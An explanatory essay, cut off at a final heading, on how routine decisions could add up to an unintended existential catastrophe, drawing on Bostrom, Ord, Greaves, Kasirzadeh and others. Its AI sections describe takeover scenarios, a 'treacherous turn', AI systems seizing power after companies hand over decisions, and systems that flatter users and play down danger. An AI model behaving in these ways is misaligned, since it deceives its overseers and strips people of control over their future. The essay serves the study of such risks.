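# How ordinary decisions could add up to an existential catastrophe that nobody intends

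## The meaning of existential, gradual and unintended

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent loss of most of its prospects. Researchers who study such catastrophes usually name nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence as possible causes, and their scenarios often center on an attack, an accident or a machine that seizes control. Companies, governments and researchers could also reach the same end less dramatically, through a long series of everyday decisions about what to build, what to burn and whom to employ, although none of them wants it. The argument over this possibility is partly about facts concerning economies, ecosystems and institutions, and partly about words, because "existential", "gradual" and "unintended" each cover several things that can occur separately.

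### What counts as existential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom graded dangers by how many people they affect and how severely. He reserved the word "existential" for dangers that are both global and terminal, meaning they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not qualify, even if many people died, because humanity could eventually recover.

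In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity gets stuck with: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world in which civilisation survives in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). An unrecoverable collapse has to be global, not limited to one state or region, according to the entry on the concept on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The survivors must also fail to rebuild, which Bostrom says could happen because the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach may be gone. Surviving technical records would make rebuilding easier.

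People can also be disempowered, losing the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them, while they stay alive and even comfortable. Permanent disempowerment that leaves people badly off is one of Ord's dystopias, and fits most naturally among those that, in the EA Forum summary of his scheme, none of the inhabitants desires. But permanent disempowerment is not by definition an existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that other intelligent and sentient beings could replace humans as the dominant species without this being a disaster from an impartial point of view. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of a good future will resist that. Either way, to show that a predicted loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe, a writer still needs to argue that it would last and would destroy most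 of what matters.

Greaves also sees a problem with the word "potential", which Bostrom and Ord both use. Suppose a global dictatorship takes power and has a 1% chance of ever falling. If "potential" means the best future still possible, humanity has lost nothing, because that future remains possible. Yet the concept of existential catastrophe is plainly meant to cover such a takeover. Greaves proposes using expected value instead, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had done in a simpler form in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that destroys a large fraction of this total. Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. She adds that one might want to require the loss to be permanent, to exclude an enormous but brief episode of suffering.

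This makes the definition depend on values, which people disagree about. As Greaves acknowledges, ethical views that put relieving suffering far above increasing happiness may not count early extinction as bad. People who hold such views could still want a word for permanent global tyranny.

### Speed, intention and number of actors

A catastrophe's speed, whether anyone intends it, and the number of people it takes to cause it are independent of one another. A besieging army starves a city slowly and on purpose, while a driver who falls asleep can kill someone in a second without meaning to. Bostrom's labels combine some of these properties. His "bangs" are sudden extinctions, whether accidental or deliberate, and his "whimpers" go wrong gradually but irrevocably. However, he reserved "whimper" for civilisations that have advanced beyond the human stage, and he put the slow exhaustion of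 natural resources in a separate category.

Some definitions appear to rule out gradual catastrophes. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", and sets beside it an accumulative view, in which smaller harms build up. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* gives a similar account of the wider literature, in which many independent small events do not qualify but simultaneous events or a single chain of events can. Even this stricter reading allows for a slow catastrophe, because small harms are not always independent. Emissions build up in the same atmosphere, for example, and layoffs can shrink the same tax base.

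One of the definitions that Greaves considers deals with the problem directly, by comparing two dates. Write E₁ for the expected value of humanity's future at the earlier date, E₂ for its expected value at the later date, and E₀ for what the expected value would have been had humanity died out at once. An existential catastrophe occurred between the two dates if

E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − E₀),

where α is the large fraction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that E₀ is zero, α is 50%, and each of a hundred decisions cuts the remaining expected value by 2%. No single decision comes near the threshold. After thirty-five of them more than half the value has gone, and after all hundred about 87% has. Greaves herself leans towards a definition based on the evidence an observer has, because the comparison of dates requires someone to say which kind of objective chance is the relevant one. For losses that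 arrive in small pieces, though, the comparison of dates is easier to work with.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg give the most useful scheme for the number of actors. They classify dangers by how many people trigger them and by what those people know and want. They put the line between "few" and "many" at roughly a hundred thousand to a million people, but they think most plausible dangers fall well to one side of it, because either a company or a military unit is enough to trigger them or it takes the population of a major power.

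| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresees the harm | Unseen risk: a new technology with an unknown danger | Latent risk: fossil fuels before people understood warming |
| People foresee the harm but do not intend it | Accident risk: an engineered pathogen escapes | Commons risk: states fail to act together on warming |
| People intend the harm | Malicious risk: extreme terrorism | Conflict risk: war or genocide |

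An ordinary action is routine, usually lawful, and defensible when considered alone. Examples include a utility ordering another gas turbine, a ministry renewing a subsidy, and a laboratory repeating a protocol. A critic who judges such an act only by its own effects can easily miss the combined effect of a million similar acts.

The link between an act and its outcome has to be more than chance. Greaves imagines someone who helps a stranger across the road, which changes which people are born and so leads to a totalitarian takeover a century later. It would be strange to call the help a catastrophe. One answer she considers is to require that the causal chain be predictable, or that it survive small changes in the starting conditions. The same requirement makes sense for ordinary actions. Burning a tonne of coal adds a little to warming more or less whatever else happens, while helping a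 stranger does not push history in any particular direction.

### Four senses of "unintended"

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about the "unanticipated" consequences of purposive action, and later writers, including Merton himself, came to use "unintended" instead. The two words differ in meaning, since people often anticipate a result they do not intend. An outcome is unintended if nobody aims at it, either as an end or as a means. This definition doesn't specify what people knew, and it fits at least four states of mind.

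The people whose decisions cause harm may not have foreseen it at all. Builders and manufacturers used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it damaged health. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give this as an example of a latent risk that caused harm short of extinction.

An unintended outcome may be one that people foresaw and ignored. Someone has the information, perhaps in another department, but the people who decide give it no weight. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists the "imperious immediacy of interests" among Merton's sources of unanticipated outcomes, meaning that an actor wants the near result so much that they stop considering later ones. The list also includes ignorance and error, which better information corrects more readily.

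A decision-maker may instead foresee the harm, accept it, and go ahead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives an example of unintentional omnicide, where omnicide means the killing of all or almost all humans. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland because farming pays less, and people starve. Many accept the deaths as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress.

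An actor is reckless when it knows that its action could cause harm, does not expect it to, and takes the chance without adequate reason. Bostrom observes that a state can even gain an advantage by deliberately making its own control systems risky to frighten an opponent. Such a state intends the risk but hopes the harm never happens.

The remedy depends on the state of mind involved. Research can expose a danger that nobody has noticed, but it does little about one that a board of directors already knows about and has accepted. Blame can deter people who ignore a harm or gamble with it, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that it also gives them a motive to hide what they know. A single outcome can involve all four states of mind, because people in different offices can contribute to it.

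Critch and Tsimerman define intention more broadly than this report does. If someone sets out to kill some people and nearly everyone dies as a result, they count the omnicide as intentional. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which collateral deaths in a murder are also murder. Their rule reflects the fact that such a disaster starts with a decision to kill, but it concerns responsibility. This report is about whether humanity could destroy itself without anyone wanting that, so it counts a catastrophe as intended only if someone aimed at the whole outcome, since a person can aim at some deaths without aiming at everyone's.

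### The point of no return

A catastrophe can become unavoidable long before its worst harm occurs. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. They want to date the catastrophe to the takeover rather than the eruption, because once the regime was secure, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. The point of no return is the moment after which the people affected can no longer prevent or reverse the catastrophe, even if little damage is visible yet.

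An existential catastrophe can happen without anyone noticing it. In a case that Greaves calls "secret lock-in", a resistance movement forms under a world dictatorship and people rationally keep hoping, while only the inner circle knows that AI technology has made the regime permanent. If the public later learns the truth, Greaves would prefer to say that they have learned of a catastrophe, not that the discovery is itself a catastrophe.

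A slow process can have an early point of no return even without a dictator. This happens when damage continues after people stop adding to it, as it can past a tipping point, or when the process uses up the means of stopping it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention harms with so much momentum that people cannot stop them. They also describe societies that lose an important capability, such as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, and die out hundreds or thousands of years later. Bostrom, writing about competition among future beings, says that choices made soon may set civilisation on a course that nobody can later change.

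It is often unclear exactly when an existential catastrophe happens. If there is still a 1% chance of escape, saying that humanity "can no longer" escape is a statement about probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept the implication that a regime that takes power and later destroys the last hope of escape has caused two existential catastrophes. In a slow decline, the chance of recovery might shrink over decades, with no year that stands out.

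### Five cases

The first case is a nuclear war started by a false alarm. An early-warning system malfunctions, and a government that believes its destruction is imminent fires what turns out to be the first shot. A nuclear winter follows and humanity dies out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class this as an accident. Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule it would seem to be intentional, since whoever gives the order means to kill. In the strict sense the extinction is unintended, because nobody aims at it. Few people trigger it, and it probably becomes unavoidable within hours, though hunger may go on killing for years. The launch is not an ordinary action, but keeping missiles on hair-trigger alert year after year arguably is, and Bostrom thinks that large arsenals in that condition inevitably carry a significant risk of accidental war.

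A war of attrition is gradual and deliberate, and it needs whole populations to sustain it. Each side kills in order to win. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that most belligerents want the harm only as a means to an end, and that they fail to reach settlements that would be better for everybody. If the war damages civilisation beyond recovery, the collapse is unintended even though somebody intended nearly every death along the way. The word "unintended" fits less well if each side sets out to exterminate the other, because somebody then intends each death, although nobody intends for everyone to die.

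People burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they realised that this altered the climate, and they carried on afterwards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore treat warming as partly a latent risk and partly a commons risk. Emissions build up slowly, billions of people contribute to them, and most of the contributing acts are ordinary. It is much less clear whether the result is existential. Bostrom listed moderate warming among the disasters that humanity could endure and runaway warming among the sudden disasters, which shows that a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect. Greaves describes an intermediate case, in which extreme warming permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. That would meet her definition of an existential catastrophe.

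A worldwide fall in births could end humanity without killing anyone, which would be an existential catastrophe but not omnicide. Critch and Tsimerman leave it out for that reason, and apologise in case the omission is a mistake. Bostrom set gradual loss of fertility aside as too unlikely, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include an environmental change that pushes the number of viable offspring below replacement. The cause affects when the decline would become irreversible. If people are choosing small families, each generation can choose otherwise, so the point of no return may be centuries away or never come. If something in the environment has damaged fertility, that point could come while the world is still crowded.

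A handful of people can cause a laboratory leak. If they knew that a pathogen might escape despite their precautions, the leak is an accident in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' sense, and whether it was also reckless depends on how good the precautions were and what the work was for. Sometimes researchers do not foresee the danger. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus for controlling mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. An epidemic that followed a leak would unfold faster than the other slow cases, but the risk of one can build up gradually. In an invented example, if a thousand laboratories each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disastrous leak every year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 39%, even though each laboratory's own risk would be tiny.

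## The argument and how it differs from deliberate takeover

People who argue that ordinary decisions could end humanity often support one part of the claim, such as the damage that pollution does, and leave readers to supply the rest. In full, the argument has five steps:

1. Human survival, and people's control over their own future, depend on conditions that no single actor maintains.
2. Ordinary actions wear these conditions down, each by an amount too small to deter anyone.
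3. The actors carry on, although they would all prefer to survive.
4. The losses pass a point of no return.
5. People then die out, or survive but cannot recover.

The argument fails if any of its five steps is false. But it concludes only that such a catastrophe could happen, so no step has to be certain. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance. At 50% per step, the chance is about 3%, which is still high for a catastrophe this severe.

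### What each step needs

The first step holds only where people depend on something that they cannot easily replace and that nobody has the job of looking after. A stable climate fits that description better than a national currency, which a central bank looks after. People may also hardly notice the thing they depend on. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' labour, has little incentive to keep those citizens represented. If that is right, governments' need for workers has been protecting people, though no employer hires anyone to maintain that protection.

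For the second step, the harms have to add up, and each has to be small enough that nobody would refuse it. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* why even a cautious regulator might let them through. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a decision-maker should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. It leaves open whether to judge each choice alone or the whole series. For illustration, if a regulator tolerates at most a 1% chance of catastrophe and each of a hundred AI deployments adds 0.05 percentage points, every deployment passes easily on its own, but together they add five points. Vredenburgh, who takes this problem from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, adds that the limit is probably vague, so a regulator may know it is close and still find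 no single deployment that crosses it.

In *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to Vredenburgh's comments on their earlier paper. They say an ideal regulator would count the effect of this year's approvals on next year's, because AI becomes harder to remove as it sinks deeper into society. It would also notice that the total must cross the limit at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when. They accept that her point describes how politics works. But their ideal regulator would also have to be a single body with authority over the whole total, and in the second step there is usually no such body. They themselves remark that a European ban would achieve little if the United States and China carried on.

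The third step has to explain why people who stand to lose everything do not stop. Even well-meaning, intelligent people may fail to see the danger, or see it and be unable to end it alone. But the step does require that all the usual checks (prices, laws, protests and treaties) fail or come too late. That is a strong requirement, and much of the criticism below concerns it.

In the fourth step, damage must happen faster than repair, and repair must eventually become impossible, not just expensive. A ministry that has dismissed its inspectors can hire new ones, but nobody can quickly refill an aquifer that took ten thousand years to fill. The deaths may then take years to follow. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, from early 2025, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a forecast of this delay by the researcher known as Davidad. Davidad thought an irrecoverable loss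 of control might be only one to five years away but put extinction at ten to twenty years away, because robots that can do physical work are hard to build.

Evidence of ordinary harm supports the fifth step least. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, as Kasirzadeh acknowledges. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a disruption can spread, but the economies and supply chains recovered, and the fifth step is about damage from which people do not recover.

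### Decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Kasirzadeh considers only AI and contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, existential risks from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans, "concern the possibility of abrupt large-scale events that lead to humanity's extinction" or to an irreversible decline in its potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, the risks come from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". Together these disruptions weaken the resilience of whole systems "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

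Kasirzadeh takes Ord to represent the decisive view because of his remark about a single decisive event. He added that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". As a definition, this specifies when humanity fails but not how long the causes took to build up. Ord plainly accepts that causes can be slow. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes in a footnote, he contrasts nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, with climate change, which involves "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world". So the disagreement with Ord is mostly about words. A century of emissions could lead to the decisive moment in his sense, and if we compare two dates, as Greaves does, the whole century could count as the catastrophe.

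Proponents of this argument disagree with people who expect a superintelligence to seize control about what would cause the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to identify three differences between the two routes. First, a takeover starts with one superintelligent system, while an unintended catastrophe starts with many AI systems causing local trouble. Second, a superintelligence affects nearly everything at once, while ordinary systems disrupt particular clusters, such as credit markets or news. Third, a superintelligence strengthens itself in one direction with nothing to counterbalance it, while the smaller disruptions worsen one another until society can no longer correct itself.

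The accumulative and decisive hypotheses are claims about the world, so someone could in principle find out which fits, though it would be difficult in practice. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything, and replies that its complexity makes it more realistic and helps identify what to monitor. But a realistic model can still give no forecast, and she leaves open how to set the thresholds at which disruptions become critical. Until someone sets them, almost any series of bad events is compatible with the accumulative hypothesis. She also says there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis, but that gives no reason to think it more plausible.

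The distinction also matters to a disagreement among researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2023 television interview that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that if discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs can add up to a collapse, the two sets of worries can't be separated so neatly. This argument applies only to harms that contribute to such a collapse. An unfair hiring program can be a serious wrong without making one more likely.

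Later writers have used "decisive" and "accumulative" differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats both as kinds of "systemic" risk, and lists the erosion of shared knowledge, mass unemployment and human enfeeblement as accumulative risks. It puts the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until it is strong enough to attack, under misalignment, so "decisive" there does not necessarily mean a takeover.

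### Control, weak systems and resistance

Vredenburgh adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks but bases it on who holds control. In her account, decisive risks come from agents who have centralised control over some means of destruction and act intentionally, as in nuclear war. Accumulative risks arise when many closely interconnected institutions, which nobody controls centrally, become fragile together. Banks become fragile in this way before a financial crisis, even though no single bank is powerful enough to manipulate the world economy. Defining the categories by control sharpens the contrast, but it is unclear where an abrupt accident, such as a deadly laboratory leak, would fit.

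Cappelen and colleagues had argued that humanity could survive powerful AI in four ways, one of which is a "technical plateau", where AI stops getting more capable in the ways that matter. Vredenburgh uses the distinction to object that a plateau would not remove accumulative risk, because existing systems could go on weakening banks, armies and governments. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model covers very long periods. If relatively weak AIs led to extinction over hundreds of years, those AIs were powerful enough to cause extinction, so there was never a plateau in their sense. This reply saves their classification by defining a plateau to exclude any AI that eventually causes extinction, but people living through an apparent plateau still couldn't tell from the systems' capabilities alone whether they were safe.

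Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises the gradual accounts of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that only makes things worse, in societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He points to past resistance by the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, so they may organise more effectively than weavers did. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

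Jedlička slightly overstates the first charge. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and she assumes that society has some capacity for self-correction when she writes that this capacity diminishes. His larger point still holds, since neither account says much about organised resistance. It is unclear whether such resistance would work. Jedlička grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest that led to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. They do mention New Jersey, where a law inspired by fears of automation still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol.

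Resistance can also add to the damage. Jedlička expects the mere approach of very powerful AI to cause an abrupt break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", perhaps between a bloc that depends on AI companies and one that has lost its livelihood. If he is right, a smooth decline looks less likely, but a catastrophe may be no less likely, because a violent conflict could itself be the shock that a weakened society fails to survive.

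### Sorting catastrophes by who means to kill

Critch and Tsimerman classify omnicides involving AI by intention, not speed. They use a decision tree that first separates unintentional omnicides from intentional ones, then divides the intentional ones by who intended the killing: states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI itself. A disaster that fits more than one category goes into the first that fits, so a war that a government began and a company's machines finished would be classed under states. They regard the five categories as exhaustive and illustrate each with a story.

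| Who means to kill | What builds up slowly | How most people die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines displace people from work and politics | Farming gives way to infrastructure for machines |
| A state | Countries trade less and let drones defend their borders by fixed rules | Automatic retaliation grows into a world war |
| An institution | Robotics companies come to rival governments | A company under threat releases a pathogen |
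| Individuals | Simulated atrocities become a pastime and the idea of extinction gains followers | Groups rehearse an attack in simulation and then carry it out |
| An AI system | Companies hand over more and more decisions | Two AI systems seize power, and later use the survivors as raw material |

All five stories include a long, slow phase, even the four that Critch and Tsimerman class as intentional. In the story about states, leaders tighten their drones' instructions to look tough during negotiations. Loosening them again looks weak, and the drones keep fighting as the people die. No leader wants everyone dead, so the omnicide is unintended by the stricter test of whether anyone aimed at the whole outcome, although many people intended to kill. The company in the third story is harder to classify because it has vaccinated its own staff and wants a bargaining chip, but it aims the pathogen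 at people everywhere.

Applying the first category also takes some judgement. In the unintentional story, machines kill the people who revolt, so some of the deaths are intended. Critch and Tsimerman still treat the omnicide as unintentional, presumably because most of the victims starve and would have starved even without the revolt.

The tree is useful for identifying whom to dissuade, at least when the danger comes from a specific actor such as a careless company or a hostile state. It is less useful for distinguishing fast catastrophes from slow ones, since an experiment that accidentally killed everyone in an afternoon would fall into the same category as a famine that took decades.

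### Capability, warning and control

A takeover needs an actor strong enough to defeat everyone who resists. Kasirzadeh usually has a superintelligence in mind, though she allows that a narrower system with extreme abilities might be enough. A catastrophe by accumulation can happen with much weaker systems, and its environmental versions need no AI at all. But the version that Kulveit and colleagues defend assumes machines that outcompete people in almost every role, from paid work to companionship, even though those machines do not have to seek power or act together.

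Writers disagree about which route would give more warning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a decisive event offers a concrete scenario to imagine and discuss, whereas gradual harm may have no single event that reveals the pattern. Vredenburgh uses banking to illustrate why small accidents may not serve as warnings. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, and as long as a struggling bank could borrow from another, its trouble did not lead to stricter rules. The system looked sound until it had almost no slack left. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh would like comparable tests for societies that depend on AI.

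Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written on AI-enabled coups, takes the opposite view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that a takeover may be noticed too late to stop, and that whoever is behind it will be working hard to make it succeed. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to study it as it happens and respond better than they could today. He is right that time would help, but it is uncertain how much there would be, since Mowshowitz notes that "gradual" in this debate can mean a handful of years. Time also helps little if people cannot recognize the signs or have already given up the means to act on them.

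The developers of a dangerous system could prevent a takeover by not building it, and a few governments could do so by forbidding it. The power to stop a gradual catastrophe is spread among many more people. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons for decisive risks, and a network of monitors in different sectors for accumulative ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains why the gradual kind is hard to stop at its source. The hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which is what customers want, so most efforts to reduce the risk have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

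Davidson thinks only a few people's decisions matter. If a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, he sees no reason why they would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves. Mowshowitz thinks every firm, country and household takes part in the competition. He considers limiting the use of AI much harder than pausing its development, and asks how people who cannot agree on a pause could agree on limits. Both could be partly right, because a small elite might protect itself and let everyone else lose influence. Davidson does regard extreme concentration of power as a real danger.

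The two routes differ most in what technical alignment would achieve. Aligning an AI system means making it do what its developers or users intend. If every powerful system were reliably aligned, none would try to take over on its own, though a person could still use an obedient system to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. A company's AI may do exactly as the company asks and still help it replace its workers and lobby against rules that would have protected them. Mowshowitz says that people could lose control even if the systems never disobey, revolt or collude.

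Davidson doubts this. He thinks the most convincing gradual stories either depend on misaligned AI or end with some humans in charge of the rest. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are a tenth as likely as catastrophes from misalignment or extreme concentration of power. His main reason is that aligned systems could truthfully tell people where events were heading. He also builds the strongest case he can against his own view, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In that case, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, users come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and companies sell what users prefer. Much of the dispute depends on whether systems that tell people what they want to hear count as aligned.

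### Mixed cases

Cappelen and colleagues point out that AIs might gather power gradually and then destroy humanity suddenly, so the risk would be accumulative even though the ending was abrupt. The AI story in Critch and Tsimerman's classification follows this pattern. Companies that let AI run them outperform their rivals, and their employees end up merely approving its instructions. After the takeover, the survivors do not notice the machines building an economy that can run without humans, because nobody can still investigate. Anyone who asked only whether the AI could win a war against humanity as it is now would underestimate the danger.

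A catastrophe can also start suddenly and then unfold slowly. Cappelen and colleagues mention a nuclear escalation that leaves the survivors living at bare subsistence in a nuclear winter. If they never recovered, most of the loss would come gradually, in the years after the escalation.

Sometimes the probability of a catastrophe accumulates before any damage occurs. Vredenburgh points out that each decision to build a slightly more advanced AI system may add a little to the chance of extinction, even if extinction would happen all at once. Nuclear weapons are similar. Kasirzadeh likens their spread to the accumulative route, while Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as the model of a decisive risk. These comparisons don't conflict, because the first is about acquiring the weapons and the second is about using them. Ordinary decisions can therefore help give someone the means to carry out an attack,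 even though the attack itself would be deliberate.

A sceptic can argue that every scenario of gradual catastrophe ends in a decisive act, so the slow build-up is only background. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 ends with a cyberattack on power grids across three continents, which somebody presumably launched on purpose. How much attention the final act deserves depends on how easily another act could have taken its place.

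Suppose, for illustration, that twenty independent shocks threaten a weakened society in a given year, and that each has a 5% chance of bringing it down. The chance of collapse that year is about 64%. Preventing one of the shocks lowers this only to about 62%, while repairing the society so that each shock has only a 0.1% chance of bringing it down lowers it to about 2%. Now suppose that in a second society, nineteen of the shocks already have a 0.1% chance and the twentieth, an AI system preparing an attack, has a 60% chance. The chance of collapse is about 61%, and stopping that system lowers it to about 2%. The sceptic is right about the second society, but in the first, a government that foiled the attack would have gained very little, because the other nineteen shocks would still threaten it.

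Some gradual scenarios have no final triggering event. If farmland shrinks year by year and fewer people can afford food, that process alone can cause the last deaths. Kasirzadeh's definition would exclude such a decline because it requires a triggering event and a collapse, but the decline still fits the accumulative route in the wider sense, where many smaller harms build up over time.

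## Does everyone's need for a habitable world prevent catastrophe?

The third step of the argument, in which people carry on even though they would all prefer to survive, is probably the hardest to believe. A painter needs viewers, a company needs customers, a government needs a population to tax and defend, and parents want their children to have somewhere to live. All these goals require living people, who need food, water, air, a tolerable climate and working institutions. The shared-need argument is that nearly every actor therefore has a reason to keep the world habitable, whatever else it wants.

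The premise that everyone needs a habitable world is hard to dispute, because it can be true even if people agree about nothing else. Art, profit, national power and family life all depend on people being alive, so a nationalist and a pacifist would both lose everything they were working for if humanity died out. There are exceptions, even among people who wish nobody harm. Someone who thinks morality consists of keeping their own promises can keep them until humanity dies out, and an egoist may care only about the next forty years.

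There is fairly good evidence that few people want humanity to go extinct, so deliberate omnicide should be rare. But that does not guarantee that humanity is safe, even if every actor is well informed and values its life highly.

### People who want extinction and people who would risk it

A few people do seem to want everyone dead. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) gives historical examples of several kinds. Torres had earlier suggested identifying such people by asking whether they would press a button that instantly killed all humans. Most terrorists would not, because their goals require survivors. A rebel who wants to free a country, for example, needs people to live in it. Those who might press the button include believers who want to hasten a prophesied apocalypse, radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without us, and people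 who think ending all suffering would justify ending all life.

It is hard to tell how many of them mean it. A standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that both Aum and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members of Aum after the attack, concluded that they expected outsiders to start the apocalypse and hoped to survive it and rebuild.

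Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would help destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 today. They have done little damage so far because mass destruction is difficult. Bostrom imagines a world in which physicists discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Hundreds of cities would probably be destroyed, even though almost everyone would be horrified by the idea.

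Bostrom guesses that halving the number of omnicidal people would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion. If one person could kill a billion, a handful of remaining fanatics would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Omnicidal people are rare, as the shared-need argument predicts, but humanity is safe from them largely because they lack the means to kill everyone.

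Many more people might accept a chance of extinction for the sake of something else. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculations at Los Alamos indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had instead given a 1% chance of killing everyone, and settling the matter had required ten more years of study. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait and would be the only one to have it. Yet an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggests that talk of a runaway chain reaction may have dampened Hitler's interest in the bomb. Even when two enemies both fear ending the world, one may risk it because it does not trust the other to hold back. Bostrom thinks developers racing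 to build superintelligent AI could face a similar choice between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

Torres also discusses the researcher Luke Kemp's question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. Kemp's "Agents of Doom" are large institutions, such as armed forces, fossil fuel producers and technology companies, that could do enormous damage but have no wish to end the world. Torres recommends studying both groups, though Kemp's is more important for understanding unintended catastrophe.

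### A thousand actors who all want to live

In an invented example, a thousand actors each value survival at 1,000 units. Each can do something that earns it 1 unit and adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The actor's expected loss is 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.1 units. It gains ten times what it expects to lose, so it goes ahead, and the other 999 go ahead for the same reason.

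If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all thousand acts is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5%, so the joint risk is about 9.5%. Each actor expects to lose about 95 units from this and has gained 1, leaving it about 94 units worse off in expectation than if nobody had acted. Yet no actor has miscalculated or been careless with its life. Each act causes the whole group an expected loss of about 100 units, and the actor bears a thousandth of that. An actor who foresees this and holds back still faces a risk of about 9.5% from the other 999, and also gives up its gain of 1 unit.

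This is a collective action problem, and it does not depend on the exact numbers. Write *N* for the number of actors, *V* for the value each puts on survival, *p* for the small risk that each act adds and *g* for the private gain. To a good approximation, it pays each actor to go ahead, and all of them lose by it, whenever

*pV* < *g* < *NpV*.

With the numbers above, that is any gain between 0.1 and 100 units. Raising the value of survival moves both limits up without bringing them closer together. If each actor valued its life at 20,000 units, an act that earned it 1 unit would no longer be worthwhile, but an act that earned it 3 units would be, even though that act would do the group far more harm than good. Adding more actors widens the range. People accept small risks of death for minor gains, such as when they cross a road to buy a newspaper, so the problem can't be escaped by assuming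 that they value survival infinitely.

### Altruism, fewer actors and a known threshold

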